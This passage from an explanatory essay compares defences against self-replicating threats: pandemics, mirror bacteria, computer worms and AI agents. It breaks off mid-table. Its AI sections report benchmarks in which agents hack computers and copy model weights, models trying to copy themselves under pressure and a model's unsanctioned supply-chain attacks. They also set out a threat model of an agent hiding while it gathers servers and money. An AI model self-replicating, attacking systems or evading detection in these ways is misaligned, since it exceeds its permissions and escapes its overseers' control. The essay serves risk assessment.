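The other simulation covered 500,000 people in a rural area. Drugs alone contained strains with an R of up to about 1.6, and drugs combined with household quarantine contained those with an R as high as 2.4. Drugs became less effective if the response started 28 days or more after the first detected case, by which time there were 85 cases on average. Quarantine remained effective for delays of up to about 42 days, by which time there were 313 cases. These case counts are the closest thing in the two studies to a critical size, though the chance of success declined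 gradually rather than at a sharp threshold.

The simulations gave good reason to keep drugs ready, but less reason to expect containment to succeed. *Antiviral resistance during pandemic influenza* warned that real conditions would probably not meet most of the simulations' assumptions, and that planners should expect containment to fail. In *Pandemic Influenza*, Mills, Robins and colleagues (2006) pointed out that a strain able to start a pandemic would probably emerge more than once. If each attempt at containment has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of containing all ten of ten emergences is 35 per cent.

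The World Health Organization (WHO) nevertheless adopted the strategy and rehearsed it in its Western Pacific region for a decade. It depends on health workers detecting, investigating and reporting the first cases within three to five days (Moturi, Horton and colleagues, 2018, *PanStop*). In 2009, a pandemic strain emerged in Mexico instead of Southeast Asia, and it had already crossed the border by the time laboratories identified it. *The first influenza pandemic in the new millennium* concluded that modern travel and population density made rapid containment "almost impossible to conceive". That conclusion is too sweeping for infections that spread slowly or cause visible symptoms early, as smallpox did.

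### Rings of vaccination

If R is 5, a vaccination campaign has to make more than 80 per cent of people immune. Smallpox teams in West Africa found they could stop an outbreak with far less vaccine. In early 1967, William Foege, an American doctor, faced an epidemic in Ogoja Province in eastern Nigeria. Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles* describes how he asked missionaries over the radio to send runners to every village. By the next evening he knew where the cases were. His team used most of its vaccine in those villages, and the rest in three areas where the virus would probably spread next through markets and family ties.

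The Lasker Foundation says the team contained the outbreak within two weeks by vaccinating 7 to 8 per cent of the population, while Emory University says it took four weeks. On either account, the team relied on local superiority rather than mass immunity, concentrating its defenders around a small number of attackers, as a strong defence does against a spore.

Soon after the Second World War, C. W. Dixon had already stopped a smallpox outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, with very little vaccine. His workers vaccinated everyone in tents that had cases, and moved on to neighbouring tents only if they had vaccine left. He called this ring vaccination. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) attributes the end of transmission in 20 countries, much sooner than planners expected, to surveillance and containment. The last cases there occurred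 in May 1970, but mass vaccination had continued alongside containment and contributed to the result.

Smallpox also suited this method unusually well. It had a distinctive rash, no animal host and a long delay between catching it and becoming infectious, according to the Center for Global Development. Patients tended to be in bed by the time they could infect many others. Lane, who worked on the campaign, notes that six weeks often separated the first and last cases in a single family compound. The vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure, so a team that arrived late could still contain the outbreak. The method would have worked less well against influenza, which can pass from one person to the next in under three days.

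### Covid-19: elimination until the vaccines came

New Zealand eliminated Covid-19 after it had started to spread locally. The government closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and began a strict lockdown six days later, when there were about 200 known cases. By 8 June there were no active cases, after about 1,500 infections and 22 deaths in a country of 5 million. To keep the virus out, New Zealand required almost everyone who arrived to spend two weeks in quarantine. Screening travellers for symptoms would not have been enough, since the models in *Early Insights* suggested that it would detect only about a third to a half of infected passengers.

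This was a border defence like the one that held back the screwworm, and it had to keep out every case or catch it early. New Zealand contained several outbreaks over the next year. In August 2021, the more contagious Delta variant got in. A lockdown that cuts transmission by 75 per cent brings an R of 3 down to 0.75, but an R of 6 only to 1.5. Auckland's lockdown slowed the outbreak without ending it, and in October the government announced it would give up elimination. Omicron, which spread even more easily, caused the first nationwide wave in early 2022.

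The delay gave New Zealand time to give two doses of vaccine to about 90 per cent of people aged 12 and over by mid-December 2021, so most people had some immunity when they met the virus. Elimination saved lives even though it failed as a permanent policy. China's experience shows the danger of continuing elimination without a good plan for ending it. It kept its policy until December 2022, when many elderly people still lacked booster doses. Within two months, the country's chief epidemiologist estimated that about 80 per cent of the population had been infected.

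Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, but far too slowly to stop the spread on their own. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days. If cases doubled every three days, as they did in many places in early 2020, one case would become more than 8 billion in that time, assuming an unlimited supply of people to infect. If precautions lengthened the doubling time to a week, one case would become about 20,000. Faster vaccines are therefore much more useful when other measures slow the spread, for the same reason that slowing an attacker helps a late defence more than reinforcements do.

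### Detection to warn and detection to treat

The National Research Council's *Sensor Systems for Biological Agent Attacks* (2005) distinguishes detection to warn from detection to treat. The first happens within minutes, while people can still avoid breathing in the agent. The second happens hours or days later, when doctors can still help people who have inhaled it but haven't yet fallen ill.

The American military's detectors at the time took about 20 minutes, plus the time people needed to decide and respond, so they were more useful for treatment than for preventing exposure. The National Research Council thought warnings could work best inside buildings, where the ventilation system can respond automatically. Warning a whole city would be much harder, requiring many closely spaced and very sensitive detectors. To limit the harm from false alarms, the council suggested first changing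 the airflow in a way occupants might not notice, and ordering them to put on masks or evacuate only once there was better evidence. Filters that run continuously avoid the problem of false alarms because they don't depend on detection.

When an infection spreads between people, an alarm that comes too late for the first thousand victims may still come early enough to warn everyone else. This kind of defence is weakest against a pathogen that spreads widely before anybody looks ill, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

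*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, considers how the United States could detect such a pathogen. It proposes metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to know in advance what to look for. Laboratories would read 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft sewage at ten major airports, and 16 million longer ones from the noses of 10,000 volunteers.

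If the volunteers are typical of the population, one of them will be carrying the pathogen when about 34,000 Americans are, or one person in 10,000. That is far too many for the kind of containment modelled in the 2005 simulations, but detecting an infection at that level instead of when one person in ten has it gives about ten doublings of extra warning. This is a month if cases double every three days, and ten weeks if they double every week. Such systems still need development. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their work, announced in July 2026 that the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity was inviting its first research proposals for detecting unknown pathogens.

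### Defences that work without knowing the pathogen

Vaccines and most drugs have to fit a particular target, whereas a filter doesn't need updating when a virus mutates. *The four pillars*, an essay on biosecurity, argues for relying more on such barriers because every pathogen must physically enter a body to harm it.

For a fast-spreading airborne disease, Patel and colleagues recommend that all vital workers have reusable half-mask respirators that filter exhaled as well as inhaled air. Filtering exhaled air would not directly benefit the wearer, but it would help an epidemic response by protecting other people. They also want every vital workplace to have enough air cleaning for 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour.

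These stocks have to exist before the emergency. In March 2020, the US health department said its stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that the country might need in a severe year-long pandemic. Fewer reusable respirators would be needed, because each can last for months with changes of filter. As an illustration, if 50 million workers each needed a $30 respirator, the first set would cost $1.5 billion, with replacement filters, storage and fit testing on top.

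Far-ultraviolet light could clean the air without anyone having to wear protective equipment. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* says that wall or ceiling lamps with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres can rapidly inactivate bacteria and viruses without significant risk to people. SecureBio advocates the technology, and its safety claim needs some qualification because the lamps also produce ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals indoors. Glycol vapour could also disinfect the air, and GCBR Organization Updates (2025) reported that Blueprint Biosecurity was seeking research projects on it. The 2026 newsletter mentions Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections.

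Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defences against even very severe outbreaks are plausible. But they assumed fast-moving officials and wide public cooperation, to judge the equipment separately from the people who use it. Covid-19 showed how far real conditions can fall short of that assumption. Respirators can't protect people until they are distributed, and wearing one only some of the time gives much less protection than its rating suggests.

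The same study considers a pathogen that multiplies in the environment, so that avoiding infected people no longer helps. It proposes full-body suits and shelters that blow in filtered air, keeping the pressure inside slightly higher than outside so that air leaks out through any gaps instead of in. Its main recommendation is to build and test prototypes and answer basic questions about how well the equipment performs, so this work is still at an early stage.

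The essay *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* gives an encouraging price, but its author has started a company and may sell the shelters. Even at that price, one for each of roughly 130 million American households would cost $1.3 trillion. The occupants would also need food, water, power and medical care, and someone would have to go outside to provide them.

### The hardest case: mirror bacteria

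Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, but scientists who follow the field think it might become possible in 10 to 30 years, or sooner.

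In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had once hoped to create them. *Mirror Bacteria* (2024), from AMR.Solutions, a newsletter on drug-resistant infections, called the threat one of "unprecedented magnitude" and pointed readers to the 299-page technical report behind the *Science* article.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises two main dangers of mirror bacteria. Immune systems might not recognise them properly, so people, animals and crops could die of infections they would normally control. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror bacteria either, so the bacteria could persist and spread around the world. The Carnegie Endowment thinks attempts to contain them would probably fail.

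Immune evasion by a mirror bacterium would lower the defenders' search rate, as a parasite's change of surface coat does, perhaps so far that they could not stop even a few bacteria. People differ in the molecules their immune systems use to recognise pathogens, and Schrom and colleagues note that this diversity can prevent a parasite from becoming invisible to a large share of the population. It would help less against a mirror bacterium. Everyone's immune molecules have the same handedness, so the bacterium might evade them all for the same reason.

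If infections came mostly from soil, dust or water, reaching the immunity threshold would no longer protect people who aren't immune. Tetanus bacteria, for example, live in soil and don't spread from person to person, so vaccinating 95 per cent of a country does nothing for the other 5 per cent. An unvaccinated person who steps on a dirty nail is still in danger, even though R between people is close to zero. A population facing such an attacker is safe only to the extent that its members are individually protected.

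Individual protection, such as the sealed suit from the 1997 debate, would then have to last for life. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected person would receive enough exposure to be infected once a month on average. Equipment that cuts exposure a thousandfold would leave a risk of infection of about 1 per cent in a year, but 30 per cent over 30 years. Keeping the 30-year risk below 4 per cent would take a ten-thousandfold reduction, with no long lapses. People who managed that would still depend on crops and animals outside.

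### How likely is this, and what could anyone do?

One good reason to doubt the worst outcome is that mirror bacteria couldn't digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, because it has the wrong handedness for their enzymes. Those who gave the warning reply that mirror bacteria could grow on nutrients that have no handedness. That seems to answer the claim that they would starve, but it doesn't establish how fast they would grow in a body or a field. Their growth rate matters as much as their ability to evade the immune system, since slow growth would give immune cells more time to find them.

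The evidence on immunity is also indirect, coming from experiments with mirror-image molecules and from knowledge of how immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria. So AMR.Solutions (2025) writes that mirror bacteria "are predicted" to evade many natural controls. Testing this prediction on a living mirror bacterium would require creating the dangerous organism. Because the potential losses are so large and possibly irreversible, the uncertainty is a reason for caution.

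Filters, heat and ultraviolet light would still work against mirror bacteria because they don't depend on handedness. The mirror image of an antibiotic should affect a mirror bacterium as the original affects an ordinary one, so chemists could probably develop treatments for people. Treating wild plants and animals across a continent would be much harder. Medicine could therefore save many people while leaving the bacteria in the environment. RAND's suits and shelters, which are meant to protect people until medicines arrive, would not remove the bacteria either. RAND (2025) acknowledges discussions of mirror biology as part of the background to its scenario of an environmental pathogen.

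Prevention looks much more promising than defence after a release. The Carnegie Endowment says the clearest benefit of mirror bacteria would be making mirror-image molecules for medicine, which chemists can already make by other means. Governments could therefore probably ban the organisms without holding back much useful research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that those who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also argues for setting rules while the organisms are still hypothetical.

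Mirror cells don't exist, but talks about preventing them have moved quickly. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating them. AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025) describes a year of work towards a global agreement by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists and officials together on the subject. By July 2026, according to the GCBR newsletter, the WHO and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had published short explanations of the risk, and the British government had promised to work on reducing it. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created". In September, Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported on a conference on mirror life in Singapore.

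These recommendations, promises and voluntary refusals would not bind a laboratory that chose to go ahead. But no attacker exists yet, which is an advantage influenza planners never had.

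## Self-copying programs: worms and AI agents on computer networks

Some computer worms have spread around the world faster than anyone could react. Worms are also the best-measured self-replicating attackers, because those that try internet addresses at random also try unused ones, where researchers can record the attempts.

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours by attacking Microsoft's web-server software (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, 2002). Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. The number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003), and the worm reached an estimated 90 per cent or more of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer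 Worm*, 2003).

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Computers infected | over 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Doubling time at first | about 26 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Microsoft's patch came out | 23 days before | about six months before |
| What ended the spread | a timer in the worm | hardly any vulnerable computers left |

The curve that fits the 2001 Code Red data has a growth rate, r, of 1.6 per hour, which means doubling every 26 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives the doubling time as 37 minutes, probably because somebody confused it with the replication time, 1/r, which is 37.5 minutes.

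A worm that searches at random grows at a rate of roughly r = sN/4.3 billion, where s is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable computers and 4.3 billion is the number of possible addresses. Each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable computers, the formula gives a doubling time of 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. The formula is less accurate for Code Red, whose copies each tried about 11 addresses a second. It predicts a doubling time of 12 or 13 minutes.

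Neither worm could keep growing exponentially. When half the vulnerable computers are infected, half of the worm's hits land on computers it already has. If i is the infected share, then

di/dt = ri(1 − i)

The solution is the logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. On the curve fitted to Code Red, the worm takes 6.6 hours to spread from one computer to 10 per cent of the total, 2.7 hours to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and another hour and a half to reach 99 per cent. The curve predicts a peak of 2,400 new infections a minute, and Moore and colleagues measured just over 2,000.

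Slammer's spread fell below the curve early because its copies used up the capacity of their networks. After about three minutes, the copies were together trying 55 million addresses a second and could not go much faster. At that rate, they would hit 90 per cent of the computers still uninfected in three minutes. Within an hour, many network managers were blocking Slammer's traffic, which relieved the congestion but prevented hardly any infections.

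### Why the patches did not stop them

Installing the right patch made a computer immune to either worm, but many owners were slow to install it. After Code Red's first outbreak, Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of the infected computers every day. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage, the share that had been patched rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. The share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August. By mid-August, owners had patched 66 per cent of the affected computers in Britain and 13 per cent in China.

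Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, so many of the web servers must have been office computers that people switched off when they went home.

Partial patching slows a worm without stopping it. If half the owners had installed the patch before 19 July, Code Red would have doubled every 52 minutes instead of every 26. To stop it, they would have had to bring its reproduction number, R, the average number of computers each infected computer goes on to infect, below 1. A computer that stayed infected for a day could infect about 38 others while most were still vulnerable, so more than 97 per cent of owners would have needed the patch, a higher share than must be immune to stop measles.

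A careful owner's machines were therefore safe from infection whatever other owners did, but infections elsewhere could still disrupt them. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic cut whole sites off from the internet. It also disrupted cash machines at Bank of America and data entry at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Code Red crashed some printers and routers that it could not infect.

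### How fast a quarantine has to be

If patches arrive too slowly, defenders can try to block the worm's traffic until people have installed them. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have to block it. It counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95 per cent certainty, no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours.

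One study compared two methods of defending against a worm. Defenders can block each infected computer by its address, which means identifying every one separately, or filter out any message that contains the worm's code. Against a worm like Code Red, with everyone taking part, blocking addresses worked if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, and filtering messages worked if they reacted within two hours.

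The critical size explains the difference. The simulated worm had a replication time of 20 minutes, so a computer blocked sooner than that after infection infects fewer than one other on average, which puts R below 1. A filter stops every copy at once, so it only has to start before the worm reaches 1 per cent of the computers, or 3,600. An average outbreak takes 2.7 hours to get there, but some spread faster early on by chance, so the safe limit was two hours. The real Code Red grew at about half the simulated rate, so defenders would have had nearly twice as long.

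To keep infections below 10 per cent, defenders would have 18 minutes to start filtering a worm that searched ten times as fast as Code Red, and two minutes for one that searched a hundred times as fast. By the same reasoning, they would have had to block each computer infected by Slammer within 12 seconds, or filter the worm everywhere within about 80 seconds. No human organisation can react that fast, so the defence would have to be automatic, but an automatic filter can also do damage. Slammer was easy to filter because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

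The deadlines also assume that everyone takes part. When Moore and colleagues dropped this assumption and let defenders filter Code Red after two hours, the result depended on who joined in:

| Who filters | Routes covered between vulnerable computers | Computers infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of networks, each at its own edge | 75% | over 25% |
| The 20 largest internet providers | 95% | under half |
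| The 40 largest internet providers | 98% | under 5% |

A few dozen large providers protected the internet better than thousands of smaller networks, because they also carry traffic between other networks. But against a worm that searched for targets ten times as fast as Code Red, even the 100 largest providers, which cover about 99 per cent of routes, could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. By the growth formula, infections would still double about every two hours through the remaining 1 per cent.

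### Firewalls and automatic updates

Nobody built this worldwide quarantine, but software companies made individual computers harder to reach and easier to patch. Windows XP had included a firewall, which blocks unrequested incoming traffic, since 2001, but it was off by default. In August 2003, after the Blaster worm, Microsoft decided to turn it on by default, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). A free update the following year turned it on in almost all configurations, as CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) explains. Automatic updates also became common. They patched computers, as the Welchia worm had tried to do, but openly and with the owners' agreement.

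Unlike a patch, a firewall can protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. It also protects computers during the days a company spends testing a patch, which Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* gives as a reason for having a firewall. In the growth formula, firewalls reduce N. If they hide nine out of ten vulnerable computers, a worm takes ten times as long to double. Defenders could then have easily outpaced Code Red, but Slammer would still have doubled every 85 seconds.

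Microsoft had evidence that the changes worked. One of its managers told eWeek that its tools found few infections by Blaster or by Sasser, a 2004 worm, on computers with the new update. Another said that recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, as eWeek's *Sasser* reports. The new firewall setting can't explain the faster recovery, because the update came out a few months after Sasser. Better emergency planning and a simple removal tool are more likely reasons.

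Some observers concluded too soon that defence had won. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* called Sasser the last of the great network worms. When Microsoft patched another dangerous flaw in October 2008, eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* predicted that firewalls would limit a new worm, since they would probably have blocked all the earlier ones. Within months, a worm called Conficker had used that flaw to infect millions of computers. Firewalls at the edge of an office network do little to stop a worm that is already inside, and Conficker could also spread on USB sticks.

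### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Most of these computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments.

The worm slowed sharply within hours because of a lucky discovery. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address and registered it. Copies that received an answer from the address shut down. A worm without this switch would have kept spreading, so the quick end to the outbreak is weak evidence of how strong the defences were.

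NotPetya followed on 27 June. It used the same flaw, but it could also spread using login details collected from infected computers, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones in the same company. It first reached its victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, a channel normally used to deliver fixes. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It recovered the central records of its network from one surviving copy, at an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived. The office was an accidental example of the isolated refuges that the 1997 debaters had wanted to build.

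Patching remains slow compared with attack. Verizon's annual data breach study for 2025 found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of serious flaws in firewalls and other equipment at the edge of their networks during the year, and took a median of 32 days. The security company VulnCheck counted 159 flaws that attackers were newly known to have used in the first quarter of 2025. In 28 per cent of these cases, attackers had used the flaw no later than a day after it became public, so even an owner who took only a week to patch would have done so after attacks had begun.

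Most attackers who use a flaw do not release a worm, so these figures don't predict another Slammer. But self-copying attacks have continued in new places. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 packages of shared program code, using login details stolen from the developers who maintained them. Firewalls did little to stop it because programmers download such packages deliberately.

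Defence has caught up with worms that scan the whole internet for exposed home computers, but not with attackers who get inside an organisation or come in through trusted software.

### What tests of AI self-copying measure

Code Red could use only the flaw its author had chosen, so fixing that flaw protected a computer from it. An AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools, might look for a different way into each computer. To copy itself in full, it would also have to send its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, to a machine powerful enough to run them.

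The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested the parts of this task separately. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, copying weights out of a secured system, starting a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. The models were bad at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

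AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the success rate in its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, or 65 per cent. These percentages don't measure a model's chance of escaping into the world. AISI points out that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to complete the whole process. If the process takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time, it completes the process only 35 per cent of the time.

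In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues from the non-profit Palisade Research told agents to break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Some runs ended early because the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
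| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so the 81 per cent figure measures skill at the task rather than self-replication.

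In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread from one computer to three others in turn, on three continents, with no human help after the first instruction. The trial shows that a copy can make further copies, but it was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

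### Why a successful test is not survival in the world

The test computers had no firewall or software to detect intruders, and each had a flaw that was easy to exploit. The agents were also told which computer to attack. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in practice. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on any computer with the vulnerable software. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much, and needs two expensive processors of a kind that few internet servers have, so N in the growth formula would be tiny.

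Suppose there were plenty of such servers, all as badly defended as the ones in the test, and each copy made one attempt an hour. The number of copies would double every 2.4 hours at a success rate of 33 per cent, and every 12 hours at 6 per cent. Code Red doubled more than five times as fast as the quicker of these. People would therefore have time to react if they noticed the intrusion. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which is enough for 20 doublings even at the slower rate. But that figure comes mostly from intrusions by people trying to avoid detection. Moving 119 gigabytes and then running a processor at full load is much easier to notice, except in data centres where both are routine.

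A copy must also keep running. In December 2025, AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. Claude's success rate in the Palisade test rose from 16 to 81 per cent between models released three months apart, and developers have released stronger models since.

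A model that can replicate itself won't necessarily do so unprompted. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to. But in an experiment that Air and colleagues describe, more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them control of a group of servers and put them under pressure. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks weren't self-replication, but they weaken any assurance that agents will attack only when somebody tells them to. A person can also give that instruction, as Palisade did.

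### Could AI agents gather strength unseen?

Some people who worry about AI argue that an agent able to hide could win by acquiring computers or money, using them to acquire more, and revealing itself only when it was stronger than its opponents. This strategy resembles Freitas's build phase, with servers in place of nanorobots. In the more speculative versions, the agent also builds robots and factories in remote places.

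Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give a reason to take software more seriously than robot weapons. A rogue armed drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, which limits the damage it can do. Software needs neither and can copy itself. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They overstate the contrast, because software needs processors and electricity, which somebody owns and pays for.

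The usual reply is that defenders start with far more computing power and can use the same AI tools. If both sides' resources grow at the same rate, the hidden agents never catch up. If the agents start with one ten-thousandth of the defenders' computing power and double it every month, while the defenders double theirs every year, the agents catch up after about 14 and a half months. By then their computing power has grown more than 20,000-fold, and they must still be hidden.

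The more servers an agent steals, the harder it is for the agent to stay hidden. If the owner of each stolen server has a 1 per cent chance per week of noticing, ten stolen servers will probably go unnoticed for a couple of months. With 10,000, about 100 owners notice every week, and any of them can warn the rest. An agent that rents servers instead of stealing them has no victims to report it. At the prices given by Air and colleagues, a suitable processor costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. An agent that earned more than this could pay for further copies, and the main defence would be identity checks by banks and cloud companies.

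The defenders' greater resources matter only if they use them to search for the attacker, and most of the world's processors are busy with other work. Thousands of companies control the machines, and some will act late or not at all, as happened with the Code Red patch. People who fear hidden growth add that a ruthless attacker would put everything into expansion while responsible governments and companies held back. That is a fair point about the first months, but it applies later only if those governments and companies keep holding back after they find the attacker.

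The reply is convincing for an agent that has to steal its computing power, since large-scale theft is hard to hide. It is weaker for an agent that can earn money or has a government's protection. Defenders' ability to find such an agent matters more than the total computing power on each side, and nobody has published a good measurement of that ability.

Dubber and Lazar also recommend that power, water and other vital services keep manual or analogue backups, so that people could run them while their computers were down. These backups would limit the harm from copies of the agent that defenders had not yet found or removed.

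## What general models of the offence-defence balance say

Political scientists built models of the offence-defence balance for armies, though some later versions also cover software flaws, missiles and drones. Most of these models take the size of each side's force as given. That assumption is hard to make for a self-replicating attacker, which builds its force out of what it attacks.

### A ratio of costs

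In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This definition is widely used. If a country would have to spend $3 billion on forces to conquer land that its neighbour defends with $1 billion of forces, the balance is 3:1, which favours defence.

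The definition was meant to help explain when states go to war over land. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states have more reason to fear one another when attacking is cheap, and that a frightened state may attack first. He counted the benefit of striking first as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann treated it separately so that the balance would only measure what each side gets for its money. Separating the two works for armies, whose size doesn't depend much on who moved first, but works badly for a replicator, because a few hours' start can make it a thousand times larger.

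Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, noticed that some definitions also implicitly assume the balance is a fixed ratio. On that assumption, if $3 million of attacking forces just beats $1 million of defending forces, then $6 million must just beat $2 million. But an army can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both countries had spent twice as much, France might well have done better.

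Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids this mistake because it refers to the forces the defender has deployed, so the ratio can change with the size of those forces. With replicators, it does. In the earlier critical-size example, 100,000 defenders cannot stop even a small group of attackers, 200,000 can beat up to five attackers per defender, and a million can beat up to nine per defender.

### Contest success functions

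Garfinkel and Dafoe replaced the single ratio with a contest success function, a formula that gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

expected success = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Investment can mean money, soldiers or hours of work, and success can mean land taken, soldiers who get through or the probability of winning. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both investments grow in proportion. They call the result offensive scaling if the attacker does better and defensive scaling if the defender does better. In their models of an invasion and of a search for software flaws, growth helps the attacker first and the defender later.

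In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a border. At most M soldiers can fight usefully at one point, and the attackers need B times as many soldiers as the defenders to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D soldiers evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker does best by massing M soldiers at as many points as possible. At each of these, M − B × D/N attackers get through, or none if that number is negative.

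The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of ten points and a required ratio of 2:1, with M as the unit of force. Both sides have equal armies.

| Size of each army | Points attacked | Attackers through at each point | Attackers through in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When the armies are small, the defenders are thinly spread, and a larger attacking army can get through more gaps. But the attackers cannot fit more than M soldiers into one place, so as both armies grow, the defenders at each point catch up with them. Basil Liddell Hart, a British strategist, made a similar point in 1960 when he argued that defenders need a certain number of troops for each stretch of front. A much more detailed model from 1991, with several dozen parameters, also shows the attackers' advantage rising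 and then falling as armies grow.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to guard many beaches. The Allies could not have just sent more men to the same places, because Sword Beach was already congested. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every beach where they thought a landing was plausible.

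Their other model concerns "zero days", software flaws known to an attacker but not to the people who could fix them. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, both at random. The attackers can then expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero days. The table shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort. The last column is not from their paper.

| Flaws found by each side | Average number of zero days | Chance of at least one zero day |
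|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
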